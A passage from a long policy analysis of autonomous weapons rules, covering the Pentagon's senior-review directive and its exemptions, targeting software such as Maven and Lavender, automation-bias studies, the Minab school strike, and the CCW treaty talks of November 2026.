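In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023), which obtained the statement, infers that either no proposed weapon had features that trigger a review, or the department had granted waivers. The first explanation is quite plausible, because most American weapons with autonomous functions were guided munitions or defensive guns, which the exemptions cover.

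Little has been made public since then. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the process, an official declined to comment on individual systems. The organisation also asked for clarity on who decides whether a weapon needs senior review. This second gap is more important, because a weapon that its own programme office has classed as semi-autonomous will never reach the senior officials.

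A congressional watchdog has since found that the Pentagon does not always follow its own guidelines on artificial intelligence. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes the watchdog's October report, which surveyed projects that included target recognition and seeing through camouflage. The directive requires weapons with artificial intelligence to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI. The finding therefore bears on how well the directive works in practice, but it does not show that any weapon skipped a senior review.

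### The revision that President Trump ordered

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the revision that the June memorandum had ordered. The memorandum is unclear about what a revision would contain. In it, the White House tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer or faster reviews. The White House also wants all the artificial intelligence they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Read literally, this standard is stricter than the current directive, since nobody can monitor or correct a munition out of radio contact.

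In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A weapon that misidentifies its targets can kill the people who launched it, so even officials who care little about the Geneva talks have reason to want it tested for that.

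Congress has mostly responded by asking for information. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2024 fiscal year requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why. The following year's law added a requirement to report annually, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

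The U.S. Congress next addressed waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon, and give the reason and expected duration. The duty also applies to waivers under any directive that replaces the present one. The same section adds legal reviews to the annual report, so Congress should learn about both kinds of check. None of these laws lets the committees block a weapon, and part of a waiver notice may be classified.

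The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 goes further. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would write the directive's review process into law and require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. It would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that the weapons work against enemies who adapt. However, the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave too few testers to do this.

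### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

The dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may restrict how the government uses its product. It had little to do with the directive's definition, and neither side needed to settle whether a particular weapon was autonomous or semi-autonomous. The directive has no "fully autonomous" category. Anthropic used that phrase for weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, whereas the directive's autonomous category also includes supervised weapons such as the Phalanx. A contract using Anthropic's phrase would therefore have restricted fewer weapons than one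 using the Pentagon's term.

The June memorandum favors the government over its AI suppliers on who sets the limits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to prevent the use of a system on which American forces depend. If suppliers can't impose limits, the Pentagon's own reviews matter more.

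### How Britain divides the work

According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas in addition to the same law. Britain, unlike the United States, is a party to Additional Protocol I, a treaty that obliges it to review every new weapon. Military lawyers from Britain's three armed services carry out the reviews.

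Britain has not published an equivalent of the American senior review, in which the definition of autonomous weapons determines which ones need extra approval. Its 2022 policy on military artificial intelligence rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. Rules issued in 2024 set requirements for artificial intelligence across British defence, including in weapons.

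British rules thus depend partly on the technology inside a weapon, while the American senior review depends on who selects the target. A small drone that uses learned image recognition to follow a tank its pilot has chosen would come under the British rules on artificial intelligence but would not need American senior review. The Harpy matches radar signals using decades-old technology that might not count as artificial intelligence in Britain, but the weapon would need approval twice in the United States. The American approach is better at identifying simple machines that choose their own targets, while the British approach is better at identifying unreliable software in weapons that a person aims.

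### Whether exemptions reward designs just outside the category

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous" and says the alternative is to qualify for an exemption. A programme manager with a deadline will usually prefer the exemption. The risk is that designers will keep their weapons just outside the category that requires senior review, for example by adding an approval button that operators press without thinking.

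Sometimes this incentive has the effect the policy should have. If the makers of a SPICE-250-type bomb remove the software that lets it attack substitute targets, they avoid senior review and the bomb becomes less likely to hit something its pilot never chose. But if they leave the software in and only tell crews in the manual not to use it, they may avoid the review without making anyone safer. Just Security reports that armed forces already field some weapons as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone, although the weapons can operate fully autonomously.

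The directive partly guards against this. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review unless another exemption covers it. Officials must also document any decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require anyone to send the documents to the senior reviewers. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also depends on how people intend a weapon to function, which can change much faster than the weapon itself. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks.

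Defenders of the exemptions can answer that low-risk weapons should not have to wait for approval behind high-risk ones. This argument is convincing for the Phalanx. Navies have decades of experience with it, few civilian objects approach a ship the way a missile does, and a delay in replacing old guns would leave sailors exposed. The three officials who approve each weapon have limited time, and they should spend it on riskier weapons, such as a munition that searches a valley for vehicles. Exempt weapons still have to pass a legal review and realistic tests.

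The same answer does not justify letting a programme decide for itself that a weapon is low-risk. The Pentagon could keep the exemptions but send every exemption decision to the working group, which could call in doubtful cases for review. It could also treat a weapon as autonomous if its users could switch on a search mode without new engineering. Some weapons that now avoid extra approval would then need it, but a single order could switch these weapons from following one chosen tank to hunting for any tank in the area.

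## Targeting software and approval by a human in name only

A weapon may not count as autonomous if a person has to approve its attacks. Decision-support systems such as Israel's Habsora and the Pentagon's Maven propose targets for people to approve, so they fall outside nearly every definition of an autonomous weapon. How much this matters depends on how carefully people check the proposed targets.

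### Why definitions leave out targeting software

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase, while targeting software can help in all four. It can put people on a target list because their habits resemble those of known suspects, or estimate the damage after a strike. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone data to alert its operators when a chosen person reaches a particular place.

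In their terms, an autonomous weapon executes a targeting decision, while software informs a decision that a person then makes. Most definitions make the same distinction because they require the system to apply force. SIPRI researchers noted in February 2025 that the UN expert group's draft would not cover decision-support systems.

There is good reason to distinguish targeting software from autonomous weapons. Many of the controls states have discussed for autonomous weapons, such as self-destruction or a limited search area, make little sense for a program that ranks files at a headquarters.

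The law of armed conflict still binds the people who use targeting software, because its duties fall on whoever plans or decides on an attack. An officer who receives a target from Maven has the same duty to verify it as one who receives it from an informant. The software may supply much of the information, but the officer must still make the legal judgements. Blanchard and Bruun consider it an open question how far people may rely on a machine's output when making these judgements.

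States have not settled whether they must legally review the software before using it. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that software built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare, and that software which influences how forces use their weapons is a "method". The ICRC's reading seems right for a program that selects the only few hundred buildings in a city that officers will look at, because such a program changes how an army fights.

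### What one click changes

Critics of cumulative definitions say that they contain a loophole. The argument has four steps:

1. A cumulative definition covers a system only if it identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention.
2. A system that cannot fire until someone clicks "approve" does not engage targets without human intervention.
3. The definition sets no minimum for what that person must know or check.
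4. One click therefore takes the system out of the category, and out of reach of every control that applies only to that category.

Going back to "select and engage", as the American and ICRC definitions do, would not close the loophole, because the click still comes before the engagement. A disjunctive definition would close it, because the system still identifies targets by itself. A lawyer could also argue that a reflexive click does not count as an "intervention" under paragraph 25 of the experts' report. The paragraph neither rules out nor requires that reading.

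Suppose two guns run the same software and give their operators ten seconds to decide. The first fires unless its operator objects, and the second fires only if its operator approves. Paragraph 25 covers only the first gun. But if the first operator never objects and the second always approves, the two guns carry out the same strikes.

If the operator falls asleep or jamming cuts the link, only the second gun holds its fire, because it needs approval to shoot. The approval step therefore guards against an operator who does not respond, but not against one who approves without paying attention.

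The invented example of launchers and lorries shows how much the reviewer's attention matters. In the crowded area, the software flagged on average 9.5 launchers and 10 lorries. If the reviewer approves everything, 49 per cent of strikes hit launchers. A reviewer who approves every launcher but rejects nine of the ten lorries raises that share to about 90 per cent. Both reviewers approve strikes by clicking the same button, and the definition treats them alike.

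Blanchard and Bruun say that, at worst, armies could use targeting software as "de facto" autonomous weapons, with operators passively approving whatever the system recommends. They treat this as a risk and do not estimate how often it happens.

### Accidents with air defences

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has a manual mode in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode in which the system fires by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people aboard.

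In March, a battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew fired. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. In April, another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), that battery was in auto-fire mode, and its missiles launched once the crew made the launchers ready.

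The Tornado case matters more for the loophole, because people made the decision to fire and still did not catch the machine's mistake. Trust in the machine was one cause, but the inquiry also cited the Tornado's identification equipment, which was probably not working, and the battery's poor communications. Two accidents among tens of thousands of coalition flights do not give an error rate, because there is no count of how often crews correctly overruled a Patriot.

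For *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts used public sources to examine 28 air-defence systems and studied several accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns. They concluded that operators now have a small but extremely demanding part in individual decisions. Operators mostly watch, then have seconds to judge the output of a system whose workings they may not understand.

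The study explains well how supervision fails, but it examines accidents, so it cannot show how often supervision succeeds. Air defence is also an unusually hard case because operators may have to respond to an approaching missile. An officer reviewing a building that will still be there tomorrow does not face that deadline, so any lack of time is more likely to come from the army's own schedule.

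People can also make mistakes by distrusting a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Experiments on automation bias

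Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in aviation and medicine. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made both kinds of error, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed the correct information.

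Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested a task closer to targeting. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was right and whether its source had undergone extensive testing.

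People with the least experience of AI tended to be slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how trained officers behave.

Kahn and colleagues addressed part of that gap by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the algorithm's advice themselves.

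| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow the algorithm's correct advice, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Adjusted chance of following the algorithm when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The last of the three algorithm rows best shows how people respond to a machine's mistake, because it leaves out trials in which the advice was correct. It also adjusts for age, sex, views of AI and skill in the practice rounds. On that measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow a mistake, but they followed about one in twelve.

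This is encouraging evidence that military users need not approve a system's output without scrutiny. It does not show that West Point's training caused the difference, since the cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public did. Cadets also lack the experience of targeting officers, and the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

Two features of the design probably made automation bias less likely than it would be in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer reviewing a target list sees the machine's answer first. About half of the recommendations were also wrong, whereas an officer who has approved two hundred good targets in a row has little reason to expect a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation bias errors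 when automation is consistently very accurate.

### Lavender and the claim of 20-second checks

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. Their sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks of the war reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

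The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the conditions set by law and the army's own orders.

Both sides accept that Lavender exists and helps analysts work with intelligence on suspected militants. They still dispute the length and quality of the checks, and the logs that could settle this are not public. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. They say this in a footnote and offer no new evidence, so it weakens the allegation but does not disprove it.

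If their explanation is right, the problem lies higher up the chain of command. When commanders accept weak evidence, a reviewer can spend an hour on a file, follow every instruction and still approve an attack on someone who is probably a civilian.

If the officers' account is true, the checks they describe would fall far short of the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Confirming that a person is male does not distinguish a militant from a male civilian the software marked by mistake. Lavender would still not be an autonomous weapon under any definition in use, because a person authorised each strike and a separate weapon carried it out.

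### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States relied heavily on targeting software in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Patricia Brennan, an air force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets, and Anthropic's Claude added what Brennan calls a reasoning layer. An opinion article, Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), puts the number of strikes at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them.

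A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and staff may have vetted much of the list before the war. Careful checking at that pace depends mostly on having enough staff. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. But such software is attractive partly because it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

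On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other reports differ slightly. O'Connor adds that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November, although American officials had confirmed to several news organisations that the United States was involved.

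The public knows about the inquiry only through unnamed officials. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Russian newspaper Ведомости, lists outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in artificial intelligence as the causes. A fuller summary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), reports that the site had been a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

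According to the same summary, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning to mean that somebody or something had checked the information. This would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

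How much the software contributed is still unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but this is an outsider's opinion. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, a weaker finding than a court's verdict.

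A person's approval would not settle whether the attackers had done everything feasible to verify the target. Checking recent commercial images seems feasible for a fixed site chosen before the war. Old intelligence could have led to the same strike without any software. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

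Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares a target file with recent images might well have detected the school, but it would also give reviewers another reason to assume that a file without a warning is accurate.

There is little evidence yet on whether such software reduces civilian harm overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced it. The investigation reports that harm increased when the software arrived, but the timing alone does not show that Maven was the cause.

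### Three ways to deal with the gap

States could widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that helps to choose targets. Some campaigners want restrictions that would also cover this software. In *When algorithms go to war*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons and for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including in decision-support systems, until rules and safeguards are in place.

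Widening the definition to include targeting software would remove the advantage of adding an approval button. But the SIPRI researchers warn that this could reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is and take the expert group "back to square one". Blanchard and Bruun add that the group has mostly avoided tying its work to any particular technology, so it might neglect problems specific to AI. It would also have to choose between covering only the software closest to weapons and discussing a huge range of programs superficially. A broad clause on systems that "support" targeting, like the one in the August 2024 draft, could include a digital map.

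Alternatively, states could keep the definition and write separate rules for the software. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that they could do this in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in the international summits on military AI, or in a working group under the existing Geneva talks. Negotiators could then draw on experience with AI in medicine and policing, and deal with the surveillance that supplies these systems with data.

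However, a new process would need time and expertise, and its rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons. A Patriot battery could move from one set of rules to the other whenever its crew changed mode. Blanchard and Bruun also consider relying on general principles for military AI instead of specific rules for the software. They expect this approach to be flexible but too vague to address particular risks. They think states could justify any of these approaches, and recommend only that states consider whether the software needs its own process.

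The remaining option is to define how good a human review must be before it counts as intervention. States could require that reviewers see evidence other than the machine's score, have time to examine it, and be free to refuse without penalty. Armies could test whether reviewers are intervening in any useful sense by slipping known civilian sites into the list of recommendations and counting how many they approve. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using images of fake weapons.

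This directly addresses the weakness in the loophole argument's third step, but it would be a bad test of whether a system is autonomous. The same software could count as an autonomous weapon when its reviewers are tired on a night shift and as a decision-support system the next morning. Other governments could not observe the difference, and an army could produce perfect training records while its reviewers approved everything. A strict minimum time would also rule out manual control of a Patriot when a missile is seconds away, which might push crews towards auto-fire.

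Most of these problems would be less serious if the standard were a duty on whoever approves strikes, whatever the system is called. A careless review would then break a rule instead of changing the software's category, and the standard could allow less time to review a strike on an incoming missile than one on a building. Outsiders would still struggle to verify compliance. The duty also would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab if the reviewers' second source had drawn on the same outdated database. The evidence reviewers see must therefore be independent of the software and recent enough to show what is there now.

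## How the breadth of a definition is traded against the strictness of the rules

Governments usually judge a definition of autonomous weapons together with the rules attached to it. A navy that relies on the Phalanx can accept a definition that includes it if the rules only require testing and training, but will oppose the same definition if the rules ban every weapon it covers.

The military value a state would lose under the rules can be modelled as the sum of the losses from applying them to each of its weapons that the definition covers. A broader definition adds weapons to the sum, and stricter rules increase the loss for each one. A state that will accept only a limited total loss can make large concessions on breadth or on strictness, but not on both. Where the talks work by consensus, every state has to find its loss acceptable.

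### Four combinations

| | Light rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | No effect on existing weapons, and little on future ones | A ban on weapons that no army has |
| Broad definition | Covers the Phalanx and the Harpy, but mostly repeats duties their users already have | Bans the Phalanx and the Harpy |

A ban on everything in the ICRC's definition would take away defences that many states depend on. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers its last 10 kilometres in about half a minute, so a crew that had to choose each target by hand might lose the ship. Many navies use the Phalanx against such missiles, and armies have similar systems to protect vehicles. Governments that rely on these systems would probably refuse to join the treaty, which would then bind mainly states that don't have them.

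A ban on weapons with China's five traits would not require any state to give up a weapon, because no known weapon has all five. That alone does not make a ban pointless. The CCW's 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before anyone had used one, and it had 111 parties in May 2026, as 日本時事新聞 notes. But an army might well have wanted a blinding laser, whereas few commanders would want a weapon that they cannot switch off and that kills regardless of the target.

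Broad definitions with light rules change little because the law of armed conflict already binds the users of every weapon. The expert group's September report is close to this combination. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said in a paper for the November conference that the experts had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and had only confirmed general principles. A treaty that only restated existing law could still have some value. The United States, Israel and India belong to the CCW but not to Additional Protocol I, so a new CCW protocol could bind them to written rules on precautions if they chose to join it.

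### Whether states choose definitions to suit the rules

Campaigners suspect that states pick definitions to protect their own weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* observes that the states that want to keep the word "lethal" also call autonomous weapons necessary for their security. This is consistent with the suspicion, but Reaching Critical Will opposes these weapons and is inferring a motive. A delegate could also favour "lethal" simply because the word is in the group's mandate.

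Delegates' statements about particular weapons are better evidence. Türkiye opposed a change to the definition because it would cover loitering munitions, and Czechia wanted the definition to exclude air defences. Both based their positions on which weapons they wanted to keep free of the rules.

France's record also fits the claim. In 2016, when much of the debate was about a ban, France used a definition that covered no existing weapon. By November 2025 it was one of 44 states behind Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), which supported negotiating from a draft that covered weapons already in service. Germany, which operates Patriot air defences, also backed the paper. The draft would have regulated such defences without banning them, which makes their owners' support easier to understand. French officials may have changed their minds for other reasons.

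States are entitled to think about rules while they define terms, so none of this shows bad faith. A town that bans vehicles from a park has to decide whether a wheelchair is a vehicle, but the answer matters less if the rule is only a speed limit. A definition becomes a problem when a government presents it as a neutral description of the technology and then uses it to keep its own weapons out of the discussion.

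### Two tiers

The two-tier approach is the main attempt to avoid the trade-off. States would adopt one fairly broad definition, prohibit some of the weapons it covers and regulate the rest, so the rules would no longer have to be equally strict for every weapon. A navy could keep the Phalanx under limits it already observes, while the treaty banned weapons that the navy does not need.

Supporters disagree about what to prohibit. The minimal version of the upper tier contains only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which existing law already forbids. The ICRC would add weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants similar bans, including one on weapons that target people "by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

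The table applies the minimal version and the ICRC's version to the test weapons, along with a hypothetical drone that searches for soldiers.

| Weapon and use | Minimal version | ICRC's version |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine, if the definition covers mines | Regulated | Banned |
| HARM fired at a known radar | Outside | Outside |
| Phalanx firing at missiles | Regulated | Regulated |
| Harpy searching for military radars | Regulated | Regulated |
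| SPICE-250 free to attack any tank | Regulated | Regulated |
| SPICE-250 free to attack requisitioned buses | Regulated | Not permitted |
| Small drone locked on to one target | Outside | Outside |
| Targeting software by itself | Outside | Outside |
| Drone searching for soldiers | Regulated, if users can limit its effects | Banned |

"Regulated" does not mean that every use is lawful.

Two tiers of rules let states include the Phalanx in the definition without banning it, but they don't regulate systems outside the definition, such as software whose proposals an officer approves without reading. They also shift some of the bargaining from what counts as autonomous to which tier a weapon belongs in. A government that would have argued that its weapon was not autonomous can instead argue that it belongs in the lower tier. That argument is more useful because it has to be about how dangerous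 the weapon is.

### The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC offered the expert group two additional paragraphs. One would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have a target profile that otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

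The ban depends on what the weapon searches for, so a munition that searches for tanks would remain legal even though its strike would kill the crew. Soldiers on foot would be protected from such weapons and soldiers in tanks would not, because a tank's appearance is good evidence that it is a lawful target, while a person's appearance is not.

The ICRC gives two further reasons that have little to do with the battlefield. Governments might use these weapons against their own people in policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when it is absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. These are good reasons to stop anyone from building the weapons. However, the proposed wording does not mention possession or transfer, which is surprising if one aim is to stop the weapons from spreading.

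There are serious objections to the ban. Suppose an army installs an automatic gun inside the fence of an isolated ammunition depot. Anyone who gets that far at night is very probably an attacker, so some uses of the gun might be lawful today. If machines came to recognise surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, the ban could also lead to more deaths.

The depot example is weaker than it looks, because a deserter could also reach the fence. The argument about better machines is stronger, but nobody has yet shown that such weapons work. If someone did, states could amend the treaty, which would be much easier than recalling weapons that had already spread. Compliance with the ban is also easier to check than compliance with formulas such as "human judgement and control", because a reviewer can open the target profile and see whether it describes a person.

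Checking other countries' weapons would be harder. A drone that targets vehicles and a drone that targets people may have the same camera and warhead, and a new file could turn one into the other within minutes. The proposal's words "designed or used" cover this change, but outsiders might learn of it only after an attack.

The definition would also limit the ban. Brazil's proposed condition on timing, which Türkiye resisted, seems to have survived in some form. According to 日本時事新聞, the September report excludes a weapon only when the people behind the attack decide both the specific target and the timing. Suppose an officer loads a named commander's face into a drone and sends it to search a city. The officer has chosen the target but not the timing, so the drone would probably count as an autonomous weapon. If choosing a specific target were enough to exclude a weapon, the drone would fall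 outside the definition, and so outside the ban.

### The proposed limit to military objectives by nature

The ICRC's other paragraph would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature. A mountain pass may become one because of where it is (location), a hotel because the enemy plans to turn it into a barracks (purpose), and a bus because it is carrying troops (use).

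The ICRC wants the limit because an object can return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus, for example, may be carrying schoolchildren again by then. The expert group's drafts contained this limit until July 2026.

The limit would restrict some armies much more than others. An army fighting insurgents could hardly use autonomous weapons at all, because insurgents own few tanks and radars and many of them fight from ordinary pick-up trucks. The limit might also stop a ship's defensive gun from firing automatically at a speedboat packed with explosives, because the boat is arguably a military objective only by use. Shop-bought drones fitted with grenades raise the same doubt, although a defender could argue that the conversion makes them military by nature.

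People could still attack all these objects by choosing them individually, which partly answers the objection. A hotel does not move, so nobody needs an autonomous weapon to find it. The restriction mainly hinders attacks on moving vehicles of civilian types, where a machine's mistakes would also be most dangerous for civilians. The objection is stronger for speedboats and small drones, because the defenders may have only seconds to respond. An exception for defending ships and bases against approaching craft would answer this stronger objection without letting a munition search for pick-up trucks along a road.

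The limit would not protect civilians near a genuine military target, so users would still have to judge proportionality.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia consider the ICRC's proposed additions to existing law unnecessary. Their best argument is that the general rules already apply to every weapon, including ones nobody foresaw, as the International Court of Justice held for nuclear weapons.

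The United States added practical reasons for a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It argued that states can revise such a document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also repeated the argument that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and maintained that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. According to Jurist, Russia cited its earlier paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

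Being able to revise a text quickly is an advantage for technical guidance, such as how to test image recognition, but it also makes it easier for governments to weaken the text.

Most governments at the conference replied that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. That is a weak argument for a treaty, since those laws were not designed for guided missiles either. A better argument is that lawyers draw opposite conclusions from the existing rules. Sari and the ICRC disagree about how much of the checking required by Article 57 a machine may do. Each army can adopt the interpretation that suits it, in legal reviews it need not publish. A treaty could settle these disagreements, and it could also restrict development and sales, which rules about particular attacks barely affect.

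Some governments take a position in between. Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding ones, and that every state with advanced technology had to take part. Japan's situation strengthens the argument because a protocol binds only the states that join it, and Japan's neighbours include Russia, China and North Korea. If Japan joined and they stayed out, it would accept limits that the armies it worries about did not. Another intermediate position is to write existing law into a protocol and add new rules only where states find a gap.

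The American and Russian arguments are effective against the claim that no law governs autonomous weapons, but they do much less to answer the complaint that existing rules are unclear. Even where a rule is unclear, a proposed ban may not be the right way to clarify it. Treaty supporters have made a strong case for settling when people must verify targets and a reasonable case for banning autonomous weapons that target people. Their case is weakest for restrictions such as limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, which would prohibit some attacks that are clearly lawful now.

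### The conference of November 2026

The dispute reached a critical point at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 70 of the convention's 128 parties as willing to negotiate from the experts' text, though the versions they endorsed predated the changes of early September. Opposition was concentrated among the states that participated most in the talks. Of the 26 most active at the experts' March session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

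Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Their mandate named no specific bans (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They were therefore asking other states to commit to a binding protocol before anyone knew how strict it would be.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed behind closed doors. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but gives a detailed sequence:

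- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate".
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was down to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
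- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

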